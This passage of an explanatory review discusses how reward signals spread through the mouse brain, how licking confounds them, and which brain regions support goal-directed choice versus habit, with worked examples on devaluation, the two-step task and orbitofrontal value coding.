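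Acetylcholine appears to be the teaching signal here. Neurons in the visual cortex cannot learn the delay if experimenters destroy the acetylcholine fibres there. Stimulating those fibres at a fixed time after a flash teaches the neurons that delay without any water reward. *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, a review, adds that acetylcholine affects how neurons learn a new delay but not how they express one they have already learned.

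Monk and colleagues also tested whether neurons could learn the delay from events other than reward. In seven mice, a second flash, to both eyes, followed the first after 1 or 1.5 seconds. In six others, a mild tail shock followed the first flash instead. Neurons in both groups stayed active after the first flash, but their activity did not track the delay, and the shocks strongly reduced that activity. This suggests that reward has a special role in learning the delay. However, the team deliberately used a shock too weak to excite the visual cortex directly, and a stronger one might have had a different effect.

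In 2011, Timothy Vickery, Marvin Chun and Daeyeol Lee carried out the first broad survey in humans, using fMRI to scan people as they played matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against a computer. They used pattern decoding to recover each choice and its outcome. They could decode choices from only a limited set of regions, but wins and losses from nearly every part of the cortex and the structures beneath it. Drinking cannot explain this, because the players had nothing to drink. Ties in rock-paper-scissors helped the team test whether regions were responding to anything striking. If so, a region's responses to wins and losses should be alike and differ from its response to ties, but the patterns in many regions did not fit this.

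Mark Wagner and colleagues found reward signals in the cerebellum in 2017. They imaged granule cells, the neurons whose parallel fibres carry information about the situation to the Purkinje cells. Mice moved a handle with a forelimb and received sugar water after a delay. Some granule cells responded to the reward, others responded when it didn't come, and others were active while the mouse waited. An unexpected reward produced markedly different activity from an expected one, even though the mice licked in the same way for both. Cells that came to anticipate the reward over several days of training had responded to its delivery at the start. The cerebellum may therefore use expected reward as part of the context from which it predicts what will happen next.

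### A map of the mouse brain

These experiments either covered a single region or relied on blood oxygen. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports spikes recorded throughout the mouse brain during one task. Twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory, a group spanning Europe and the United States, trained 139 mice on the wheel-for-water task described earlier. The striped patch varied in contrast, and on some trials it was invisible, so the mouse had to guess its side. A correct turn immediately earned 3 microlitres of water, and the noise after a wrong turn lasted half a second. Sessions averaged 645 trials.

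The laboratories inserted 699 Neuropixels probes on a grid that covered the left half of the forebrain and midbrain and the right half of the hindbrain and cerebellum. The probes recorded 621,733 units in 279 areas. The main analyses used 62,857 of the 75,708 well-isolated neurons, from 201 regions that each had at least 20 neurons and at least two usable sessions.

The team looked for differences between rewarded and unrewarded trials in three ways. One was decoding from the first 200 milliseconds after the water or noise. Another compared the spike counts of single neurons on the two kinds of trial, while controlling for other task variables, and then asked whether a region had more responsive neurons than chance would produce. The third, population trajectory analysis, measured how far apart the average activity of a whole region was on the two kinds of trial:

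d(t) = √([(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …] ÷ n)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the first neuron's average firing rates on rewarded and unrewarded trials at time t, and n is the number of neurons. If a region had only two neurons, and their rates on the two kinds of trial differed by 3 and 4 spikes per second, the distance would be √((3² + 4²) ÷ 2), or about 3.5 spikes per second.

| Analysis | Regions that distinguished water from noise | Regions that distinguished a left patch from a right one |
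|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 198 of 201 | 40 of 201 |
| Single neurons | 193 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Population trajectories | 200 of 201 | 104 of 201 |

The comparison with the patch somewhat exaggerates how special feedback is. The analysis covered only 100 milliseconds of activity after the patch appeared, and many visual neurons respond to parts of the screen where the patch never appeared. A strong result in a few sessions could also be enough for a region to reach significance. Even so, the response to feedback was exceptionally widespread. It was strongest in the thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, and in many regions the decoder identified the feedback almost perfectly.

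The encoding analysis measures how much each event contributes to the fitted model by removing one event at a time. The response to water, called the reward kernel, explained more of the neurons' activity than any other term, but only about 0.86% of the variance on average. Together, the task events explained little of the activity of single neurons. The team concludes that most activity in the brain was unrelated to the task, and may reflect spontaneous movements or processes that do not follow the task's timing.

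A kernel that explains 0.9% of the variance can still describe a large response. The model predicted spikes in 20-millisecond bins, and over such short periods most of the variation in spike counts is due to chance. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes per second for 1.6 seconds and 10 per second for the 0.4 seconds after a reward, and its spike counts follow a Poisson distribution. Reward doubles the neuron's firing rate, but this change explains only about 1.3% of the variance between bins. A decoder does much better because it adds up spikes over 200 milliseconds and combines many neurons.

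### Licking and sound

On rewarded trials, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second. This rhythm was synchronised across regions and recording sessions, and it matched the mice's licking, which the team tracked on video. It was absent after the noise. The International Brain Laboratory therefore infers that movement influenced the activity more than any abstract effect of reward did, and writes that the feedback responses may "partially or primarily" reflect the licking needed to drink the water. The team also checked whether electrical current from the drinking spout had produced the rhythm, and found no sign of this in the neurons they inspected.

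This caution applies to every number in the table's middle column. None of the three analyses compared trials with equal amounts of licking, so a neuron whose activity tracked only licking could pass all three. The encoding model had a term for wheel speed but none for licking, so the reward kernel would have absorbed any activity that licking caused.

Rewarded and unrewarded trials also sounded different. The valve clicked when it released water, and a wrong turn triggered the noise. Activity in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay for sound, differed most clearly between the two kinds of trial when the noise began and ended. The earliest and strongest responses came from the primary auditory cortex and a brainstem region that helps direct the gaze. Some of the earliest activity was probably left over from the turn of the wheel, which had ended only moments before.

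Movement signals were common in the rest of the task too. The team could decode wheel speed from 163 of the 201 regions. In most regions, the activity of more than half of the neurons correlated with movements of the nose, paws, tongue or pupils.

### Separating reward from movement

One of the two experiments that the International Brain Laboratory proposes would replace the water with a flash of light that makes dopamine neurons fire. Animals will work for this flash, so it should activate neurons that respond to reward but not those that respond to water only because the mouse licks. The test could still produce false positives and false negatives. Dopamine can make an animal more active, so the flash might itself cause movement. A region that receives signals about water through taste or acetylcholine might not respond to the flash, even if its usual response concerns reward.

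The other experiment would compare the same licking movements before and after the mouse has drunk its fill. Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes per second while the thirsty mouse licks up a drop. If it still fires 12 when the sated mouse licks equally fast for an equal drop, its activity probably reflects the movement. If it fires only 7, its activity depends on how much the mouse values the water or on something else that changes with thirst, most obviously alertness, since a sated mouse may also be drowsier.

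An earlier experiment, reported by William Allen and colleagues in 2019, came close to this design. They recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of mice that drank until they were sated. In thirsty mice, a cue for water produced activity that spread rapidly through the brain. According to *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice*, these responses generally shrank with satiety. Thirst therefore affects activity in much of the brain. But the responses were to a cue rather than to the water itself, and sated mice also lost interest in licking, so the experiment did not separate reward from movement.

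Other teams have compared licking with and without reward in single regions. *Reward contingency reorganizes lateral orbitofrontal cortex pyramidal neuron activity from reward-aligned to action-aligned during associative learning* describes a test in four mice. The mice first licked a spout that gave nothing, when they had free access to water elsewhere. Later they were thirsty, and drops arrived at the spout without any cue. Neurons in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex followed licking that brought water but not licking alone. Because the mice were also thirstier in the second stage, the test cannot separate the effect of the water from the effect of thirst, but it is evidence that licking alone does not explain the activity.

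Activity in the motor cortex seems to reflect more than movement, although the region is a stronger candidate for a pure movement signal because stimulating it can move a mouse's tongue and jaw. *Cell-type-specific responses to associative learning in the primary motor cortex* reports that most of the active neurons there did not respond when mice licked spontaneously between trials. Those that did often responded to the reward or its cue as well.

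*The Impact of Visual Cues, Reward, and Motor Feedback on the Representation of Behaviorally Relevant Spatial Locations* examined neurons in the primary visual cortex that became active when mice reached a rewarded place in a virtual corridor. The neurons' average signal was nearly the same when the mice licked elsewhere in the corridor (0.32) as when they were not licking (0.31). The neurons also responded to water, whether the mouse had earned it or had missed its chance and received it anyway further along the corridor.

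Signals about reward could reach the visual cortex through fibres from the frontal cortex. *Recruitment of frontal sensory circuits during visual discrimination* reports that, in mice, the activity of 17% of these fibres correlated with licking. In 64 fibre endings with a particularly strong correlation, the average signal was 0.38 during rewarded licking and 0.21 during unrewarded licking. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for eye movements and the rate of licking, so these fibres carry a mixture of licking and reward signals.

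In some regions, neural activity mostly follows licking. *Basal ganglia output (entopeduncular nucleus) coding of contextual kinematics and reward in the freely moving mouse* found that nearly all the units recorded in this nucleus followed the licks. But one example unit fired differently for similar licks in different situations, including the single licks that mice sometimes made after a mistake, so even a movement signal can depend on context.

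A large analysis of the visual cortex shows how hard it is to separate responses to reward from responses to licking in data that have already been collected. Souza and colleagues used Allen Institute recordings from 54 mice, which earned water by licking when a picture changed. They counted a unit as responding to reward only if its activity differed between trials on which the mouse noticed the change and trials on which it missed it, and also between the task and a later replay of the same pictures without water. But licking changed along with reward in both comparisons, because the mice licked when they noticed a change, did not lick when they missed it, and had no reason to lick during the replay.

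Many of the units began to change their activity before the water came, which Souza and colleagues interpret as anticipation of reward. But the water typically came about half a second after the picture changed, so this early activity could also reflect the mouse seeing the change and preparing to lick.

About two-thirds of the units fired less around reward, and this share fell from 86% in the primary visual cortex to 51% in the anteromedial area, near the top of the visual hierarchy. This suggests that movement did not simply excite the whole cortex, since most units would then have fired more. But movement could still explain the decrease, because running raises activity in the visual cortex and a mouse may stop running to drink.

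Neural responses to tongue movement and to reward would be easier to separate in a task where the two happen at different times. Chang and colleagues designed such a task for their recordings with the 1,536-site probe. After a sound, a mouse has to touch a moving spout with its tongue at a series of positions, and water comes only after a delay at the end of the series. Neurons that respond to tongue movement should be active throughout the series, while neurons that respond to reward should be active when the water comes. The mouse still licks to drink, so an analyst would need to compare activity during those licks with activity during similar earlier ones.

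### A useful broadcast or a by-product?

The International Brain Laboratory found that, after the early responses to sound, most regions began to distinguish water from noise at roughly the same time. They suggest this could reflect a common signal broadcast across the brain. Vickery, Chun and Lee had also proposed that wins and losses might influence processing throughout the brain.

With a reward signal broadcast to the whole brain, any region whose synapses keep a brief record of their activity could strengthen those that were active before a success, as the three-factor rule describes for the striatum. However, learning from this signal alone would be slow. Suppose success depends equally on independent random variations in the activity of N neurons. The correlation between any one neuron's activity and success is then at most 1/√N. With 100 neurons, the correlation is at most 0.1, and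 it takes roughly 100 trials for one neuron's contribution to stand out from the noise. With a million neurons, it takes roughly a million trials. A broadcast would be more practical if it only controlled when or how fast regions learn, while more specific signals determined what they learn.

Reward could also improve perception. *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice* reports that neurons in this midbrain structure responded more strongly to pictures shown soon after a reward, and that a decoder could detect those pictures more easily. The paper suggests that seeing better helps an animal that has just found food, because there may be more nearby, such as other apples on the same tree.

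One argument that the signals are a by-product is that information spreads easily through a densely connected brain. The team could decode the speed of a wheel from four-fifths of regions, though most have little obvious use for it. Water also makes a mouse lick, swallow and become more alert, and each of these changes affects activity in many regions. The start of licking or a rise in alertness could reach many regions at once, which could also explain why the signals have similar timing across the brain.

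Licking cannot explain all the evidence, as the human scans and the granule cells show. Alertness is harder to exclude, because a surprising reward or a win is exciting. The best evidence against it comes from a 2013 study in which John Arsenault and colleagues gave monkeys juice without showing them anything. fMRI activity fell specifically in the parts of the visual cortex that represented a picture previously paired with juice. The size of the fall depended on how unexpected the juice was and on dopamine signalling. A general rise in alertness should not specifically affect the parts that represent one picture. However, the dopamine may have affected the visual cortex indirectly, by acting elsewhere in the brain.

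The two views are also partly compatible. If a mouse licks rapidly only when water has come, a region that receives a copy of the licking command also receives a reliable signal of success, and its synapses could use that signal for learning even though it comes from movement. To test this, experimenters would have to remove the signal from one region at the moment of the outcome and see whether later behaviour changes.

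The brain-wide map supports the claim that activity differs with reward in nearly every region, although licking may explain the difference in many of them. The map is not evidence that dopamine delivers the reward signal, because the team did not measure dopamine or identify which neurons release it. The analysed activity also occurred within 200 milliseconds of the water delivery. Dopamine neurons take part of that time to respond, and dopamine's receptors then act slowly, so dopamine released in response to the water itself probably caused little of the activity.

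The map cannot show whether each region learns from reward, because the mice had already mastered the task and the team did not measure changes at synapses. The team also did not silence any region, so the recordings do not show which regions the behaviour needs. When Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced sites across the surface of the cortex in a similar task, only a few sites affected the mouse's choices, even though activity was widespread before each movement.

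The evidence for reward timing in the primary visual cortex is stronger, though it covers only one region. Destroying acetylcholine fibres there prevents its neurons from learning the delay before a reward. This is good evidence that the region itself learns from reward, apparently with acetylcholine rather than dopamine as the teaching signal. The region also appears to influence behaviour. In 2015 Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues trained rats to wait for a certain time after a flash before licking. When they briefly disturbed the visual cortex with light during the wait, the rats' timing shifted.

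## How actions come to depend on what their outcome is worth

The mice in the brain-wide map study earned the same drop of water for every correct turn of the wheel, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they turned it to get water or out of habit. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the outcome is worth to the animal and see whether the action changes too. Combined with lesions and drugs, such tests give the most direct evidence of which brain regions goal-directed action depends on.

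### Two foods and a meal

In the standard test, called outcome devaluation, a hungry rat learns that one action earns grain pellets and another earns sucrose pellets. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version in which the rat then spends an hour in a feeding cage with 15 grams of one food. Immediately afterwards, both actions are available for ten minutes, but neither earns anything. Finally, the rat can eat both foods freely, so the experimenters can check that the meal made it prefer the other food.

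Suppose that each food has a reward of 1 to a hungry rat, and that a meal of grain lowers the worth of grain to 0.1 but leaves sucrose at 1. A model-free learner stores one number for each action and corrects it by the prediction error after each result. Training brings both stored values to 1. The meal doesn't change them, because the rat has performed neither action since, so it presses both levers equally. A model-based learner stores which outcome each action brings, and computes the value when it has to choose:

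value of an action = (P(grain given the action) × worth of grain now) + (P(sucrose given the action) × worth of sucrose now)

If each lever always brings its own food, the two values are 0.1 and 1, and the rat prefers the sucrose lever. Healthy rats with limited training behave this way.

The levers must deliver no food during the test, or a model-free rat could learn the new values by trial and error. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value of the grain lever would fall to 0.82 after one rewarded press and to about 0.2 after ten. The rat would then favour sucrose without knowing which food either lever brings. The test has to be short because rats soon stop pressing levers that deliver no food.

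### When the action stops making a difference

A goal-directed animal should also stop acting if the action no longer affects the outcome. Psychologists measure this effect as

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

Suppose a rat's press brings grain 5% of the time, and grain never comes otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. In a procedure called contingency degradation, the experimenter then starts delivering grain in 5% of the moments when the rat has not pressed. Pressing brings grain as often as before, but ΔP is now 0.

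*Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* points out a flaw in the original design, which is that free food may draw the animal to the place where food arrives and leave it less time to press. Later designs therefore add a second action that earns a different food and whose relation to its outcome stays intact. Even then, a model-free learner might press less while the free food keeps coming, because it can learn that waiting brings as much food as pressing. A final test in which the animal chooses between the two actions, with no food delivered, is more informative.

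### Two neighbouring parts of the striatum

*Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, 2004) compared rats whose dorsolateral striatum had been destroyed with rats given sham surgery. After surgery, all the rats learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, in which a press produces sucrose only after some time has passed since the last reward. Extra presses therefore produce little extra sucrose, and rats trained this way tend to form habits. The researchers then paired the sucrose with nausea, and both groups ate less of it. When the rats were tested on the lever without sucrose, those with dorsolateral lesions reduced their pressing, but the sham group did not. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum behaved like the sham group.

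The lesion gave the rats a flexibility that healthy rats had lost. The healthy rats had probably also learned what pressing the lever produced, but their dorsolateral striatum kept this knowledge from controlling whether they pressed it.

Damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005), rats learned to press two levers for two different foods. Lesions of the rear part abolished sensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation, whether made before or after training. Lesions of the front part had no effect. Temporarily inactivating the rear part with muscimol also abolished both kinds of sensitivity. These rats could still tell the levers apart and the foods apart, so confusion about them does not explain the result.

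*The Role of the Dorsal Striatum in Reward and Decision-Making* (Balleine, Delgado and Hikosaka, 2007) reports that inactivating the dorsolateral striatum with muscimol has the opposite effect, making habitual pressing sensitive to contingency again. It describes a similar division in monkeys, where silencing the front of the striatum disrupted the learning of new movement sequences and silencing the putamen disrupted well-practised ones. The monkey result concerns skill more than goals, because the experimenters did not change the value of the reward.

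Disturbing a region doesn't always remove its function. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, experimenters inflamed the rear dorsomedial striatum of rats and trained them on an interval schedule. These rats stayed goal-directed under conditions that normally produce habits. They also worked harder for food when earning it required more effort, so the inflammation changed more than the balance between goal-directed and habitual control.

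### Learning the relation and using it

A rat may need a brain region to learn that pressing a lever brings grain, to use that knowledge later, or both. Experimenters can distinguish these roles by damaging the region before or after training. The table shows whether rats with such damage still chose between actions based on how much the foods were worth to them.

| Region | Damage before training | Damage after training |
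|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex, in the medial prefrontal cortex | No | Yes |
| Mediodorsal thalamus, which exchanges fibres with the prefrontal cortex | No | Yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | No | No |
| Rear dorsomedial striatum | No | No |

Rats therefore need all four regions to learn the relation in a usable form, but only the amygdala and the dorsomedial striatum to use it afterwards. These two regions probably have different roles. The amygdala seems to link the taste and smell of a particular food to how good it is to eat. Without that link, a rat would not know that the grain it has just eaten its fill of is worth less than sucrose.

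The prelimbic cortex matters early in training. *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats* (2003) reports that healthy rats respond to a change in the food's worth after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with prelimbic lesions did not respond to the change even after limited training. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) used reversible inactivation and also concluded that the region's role is temporary, as the title *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* indicates. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the lasting change happens at synapses in a region that receives prelimbic fibres. The dorsomedial striatum is the obvious candidate, since rats continue to need it.

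The thalamus has a more complicated role. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018) silenced only the mediodorsal thalamus cells that send fibres to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the prelimbic area. They used one virus to put the gene for a chemogenetic silencing receptor into the thalamus. A second virus, injected into the cortex, travelled back along the fibres and switched the gene on only in these cells. In a separate experiment, they swapped the injection sites to silence cortical cells that send fibres to the thalamus.

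When the thalamic cells were inhibited, rats adjusted normally to contingency degradation, in which some food comes free, while food was still being delivered. When they were then tested without food, they chose no differently from chance, which illustrates why experimenters run such tests. Their response to devaluation also looked weaker, but the difference from untreated rats was not significant (p = 0.068). When the cortical cells were inhibited, rats ignored devaluation but still chose correctly after contingency degradation. Knowing what an action causes and knowing what the result is worth therefore seem to depend on partly different pathways.

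Each comparison involved only 14 rats, and the team did not compare the two pathways directly. The rats also received the drug before both the training sessions and the tests, so the experiment does not separate effects on learning from effects on using what was learned.

The evidence on the orbitofrontal cortex is the least consistent. *Parafascicular Thalamic and Orbitofrontal Cortical Inputs to Striatum Represent States*, a review, reports that rats with damage to its outer part still pass the devaluation test with levers. But broader damage stops rats from adjusting their approach to a cue when the food it predicts loses value. The region may therefore matter more for what cues predict than for what actions produce, or the earlier lesions may have included the part that matters.

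In marmosets, the contingency results depend on the method and exact location. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* reports that lesions of either the orbitofrontal cortex or part of the anterior cingulate cortex made the monkeys insensitive to contingency degradation. But *Controlling one's world* reports that temporarily inactivating the front of the orbitofrontal cortex made marmosets more sensitive to it, and that overactivating the same area made them less sensitive. Permanent damage may produce changes elsewhere that brief inactivation does not, or neighbouring parts of the region may do different things. The orbitofrontal cortex is probably too large to treat as a single unit when studying this question.

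### A two-step choice for people

People can do tasks that rats would need months to learn. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced one that distinguishes the two kinds of learning on every trial without changing what the reward is worth. Miller and colleagues later adapted it for rats.

A person first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On the second screen, the person chooses between two more pictures, each with its own chance of paying money, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%. The model-based value of a first choice is

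value of A = (0.7 × value of pink) + (0.3 × value of blue)

where the value of a screen is that of its best picture. Suppose both screens and both first choices start with a value of 0.5. The person chooses A, lands on blue by the rarer route, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.4, the value of blue rises to 0.7. A model-based learner now gives A a value of 0.56 and B a value of 0.64, so it switches to B, the better route to blue. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice raises the stored value of A to 0.7 and repeats A.

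The table gives the value of A minus the value of B after each kind of trial. A positive number favours repeating A.

| Last trial, after choosing A | Model-free | Model-based | Model-based, but learning less from rare routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Rare route, win | +0.20 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Common route, no win | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Rare route, no win | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

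Model-free learners tend to repeat a choice that led to a win, whether the route from the choice to the win was common or rare. Model-based learners also tend to repeat the choice if the route was common, but a win by a rare route makes them more likely to switch. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in their 17 participants. A win made participants more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect was smaller when the win came by the rare route. The usual interpretation is that people mix the two strategies.

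The table's last column shows a problem with this interpretation. It describes someone who plans with a model but treats rare routes as flukes, and so learns from them at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.4. Averaged over the two routes, the advantage of repeating A is +0.03 after a win and −0.03 after no win. The standard analysis would count this difference as evidence of model-free learning, although the person does no model-free learning.

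Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) made this argument in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They also gave participants better instructions, including a story that explained the rare routes as the wind blowing a magic carpet off course. Those participants behaved almost entirely as model-based learners. Much of the apparent mixture in earlier experiments may therefore have come from people planning with a mistaken idea of the task.

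A learner can also look model-based without computing anything from a model, for example by storing the rule "after a win on blue, choose B". Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a model-free method, and it too ended up choosing as if it had a model. Verschure and colleagues consider a strict division between model-free and model-based learning misleading, because even stored values depend on some model that divides the world into situations. The two-step task can show that behaviour is sensitive to the structure of a task, but it is weaker evidence about how the brain achieves this.

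### The difficulty of producing habits in people

If overtraining turns goal-directed actions into habits in rats, it should do the same in people, but studies testing this have had mixed results. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people trained for three days to press keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack they had eaten their fill of, while people trained for one day pressed less. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes three later studies that failed to reproduce this effect of training.

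Two of those studies found that most participants did not adjust their pressing, even after one day, and concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that the meal had not devalued the snack enough. People know they don't have to eat what they earn straight away, so they might keep pressing to have something for later, or because they are bored, and in either case their pressing would still be goal-directed.

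To test this, the team replaced snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. They analysed 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. The amount of training again made no difference, but most participants now stopped pursuing the devalued outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. An exploratory reanalysis of the two earlier studies found more habit-like pressing among people for whom the meal had been less effective at devaluing the snack. The team's prediction that all participants would fall into a single goal-directed group proved wrong. Even so, the results make failure to adjust an unreliable sign of habit unless experimenters check what each person wants.

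People do have habits. When people must respond very quickly in experiments, they often make an overtrained response that is no longer correct, but the same people respond correctly when they have more time. Planning may usually suppress a habit before they act on it.

Brain scans offer limited support for the division found in rats. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* reports more activity in the rear putamen for overtrained responses, and more in the caudate and orbitofrontal cortex for less practised ones. The putamen result appeared only when the researchers restricted their search to the striatum, and the scans cannot show that people needed either region to make these responses.

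### Does dopamine serve only habits?

A temporal-difference error updates stored values, and stored values produce habits, which might suggest that dopamine belongs to the habit system. Rolls (2023) takes roughly this view in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. In his account, the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala learn what is rewarding, the anterior cingulate cortex learns which actions obtain rewards, and dopamine and the striatum become involved as behaviour turns automatic.

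Habits seem to need dopamine. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, destroyed dopamine neurons that supply the striatum, and rats no longer developed habits normally. Goal-directed action can need dopamine too. Naneix, Marchand and colleagues, in *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation*, removed dopamine fibres from the prelimbic cortex. The rats learned to press at a normal rate and still responded to devaluation, but they did not adjust when pressing stopped affecting the outcome. Dopamine there appears to help the rat learn what its actions cause, which is one of the two things goal-directed action requires.

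Dopamine neurons also respond to values that an animal has inferred. In 2010 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that looked at a target on the left or right. One side earned a large reward and the other a small one, and the rewards occasionally swapped sides without warning. After a monkey discovered that one target's reward had changed, its dopamine neurons responded to the other target according to its new value, before the monkey had experienced that value. A learner that stored a separate value for each target and updated it only through experience with that target could not do this.

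However, the monkeys had seen many swaps, so they could have stored values for two situations, "left is good" and "right is good", and needed only to recognise which one they were in. The experiment therefore rules out a simple model-free learner but not one with a richer representation of the situation. Daw and colleagues' brain scans support the same conclusion, with the same uncertainty. Activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors that combined model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each person's choices.

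Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change dopamine directly. Suppressing surges of dopamine stopped rats from learning about a new flavour that was worth as much as the old one, and triggering them can support learning about cues that predict only other cues. Dopamine can therefore drive learning about which events follow which, and an animal can later use this knowledge to compute values. This makes it hard to defend the view that dopamine is linked only to habits.

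### How small is the circuit?

The lesion results support a limited circuit more strongly than the recordings do. Rats still adjust to devaluation after lesions of the dorsolateral striatum or the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, but not after lesions of the posterior dorsomedial striatum, a few millimetres away. The location of such small lesions should matter much less if the whole brain contributed equally. But the circuit includes the amygdala and thalamus as well as the striatum and frontal cortex, and it does not coincide with the regions where the dopamine signal is found. Balleine and colleagues report that rats can learn the relation between an action and its outcome without the core of the nucleus accumbens, where much of the evidence for prediction errors comes from.

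Silencing one region or route at a time can make the circuit look smaller than it is, because others can compensate. For example, the prelimbic cortex sends fibres to the dorsomedial striatum on both sides of the brain. Rats still learned goal-directed actions when experimenters cut the connection on one side or blocked the fibres that cross over. Only the loss of both routes impaired learning.

Damage to a single region also cannot show which of its connections matter. To test the connection between the amygdala and the dorsomedial striatum, experimenters can inactivate the amygdala in one hemisphere and the dorsomedial striatum in the other. Each region still works on one side, but the two can no longer communicate directly within the same hemisphere. When experimenters did this just before a devaluation test, rats stopped choosing by what the foods were worth. Inactivating both regions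 in the same hemisphere, which leaves the connection on the other side intact, did not have this effect. Choosing by what an outcome is worth therefore depends on communication between these regions as well as on activity in each.

The list of regions may also be short because researchers have mostly tested regions they already suspected. Most of the 201 regions in the brain-wide map have not had a comparable test. Such tests may soon be easier to run. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that, after limited training, mice with their heads held still press less for a flavoured drink if they have just drunk their fill of it. Experimenters could combine this test with Neuropixels recordings, or silence dozens of sites in turn, as Zatka-Haas and colleagues did for visual choices.

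## How the brain selects an option and a goal

When a rat that has just eaten its fill of grain presses a lever for sucrose, it has chosen both a goal, sucrose, and an action to get it. Most experiments on choice study only how an animal picks between options that serve a goal it already has, such as drinking as much juice as it can. Researchers know much less about how an animal comes to pursue one goal rather than another.

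### Two juices on one scale

Economic models assume that a decision-maker compares all its options on a single scale. According to the 2015 primer *Representations of Value in the Brain*, this assumption led neuroscientists to expect to find values on such a scale in the brain. Economic value here means what one good is worth to the animal now, which is narrower than value in temporal-difference learning, an estimate of all future reward.

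In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported value signals of this kind in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey nearly always takes one drop of A over two of B, nearly always takes four drops of B over one of A, and chooses equally often between one drop of A and three of B. One drop of A is then worth three of B to this monkey. Using this ratio, the experimenters can express the value of every offer in drops of B and look for neurons whose firing varies with that value.

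| Offer | Usual choice | Value of A on offer | Value of B on offer | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Some neurons followed the value of one of the juices on offer, and others followed the value of the juice the monkey chose. A neuron of the second type should fire equally in the table's last two rows, although the monkey drinks six drops of one juice in the first of these rows and two drops of the other juice in the second. A neuron that responded only to taste or volume would fire differently in the two rows. A third group of neurons signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. The neurons' activity did not depend on which side each juice was on or how the monkey moved to choose it.

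These findings led to the central-comparison view, in which the orbitofrontal cortex computes a value for each good, compares the values, and sends the choice to regions that plan the movement. The review *Orbitofrontal Cortex* argues that a circuit within the region produces such decisions. But options often differ in how much effort they take, so the brain might compare actions instead of goods. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa tested this in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019) by having monkeys choose between juices, some of which required longer eye movements. Orbitofrontal neurons signalled the chosen juice before the monkeys saw where they would have to look, which suggests that the brain had already included the effort when comparing the goods.

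Brain scans of people also fit the idea of a shared scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review that questions the idea, lists studies in which activity in the striatum and the lower frontal cortex tracked how much people valued money, tastes, smells, faces and landscapes. In one study, activity tracked the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces. But each point in a scan covers many neurons, so separate groups of neurons for money and for faces could produce the same result.

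### Changing a choice with electric current

Recordings cannot show that these neurons influence the choice. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* by stimulating the region with an electrode while monkeys chose between juices. A weak current shifted their choices in a predictable direction, as if it had raised the value of the offers. A stronger current made their choices more erratic, as if it had disrupted how they valued and compared the offers.

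Neurons for the two juices lie mixed together, so a weak current affects both groups. It should still favour the juice whose offers span the wider range of values, because these neurons adjust to the range on offer. Suppose neurons for either juice can add up to 10 spikes per second, and that offers of A range from 0 to 10 units of value while offers of B range from 0 to 5. One extra spike per second then stands for 1 unit of A but only half a unit of B, so a current that adds one spike per second to both groups should make the monkey more likely to choose A. In the experiment, choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range.

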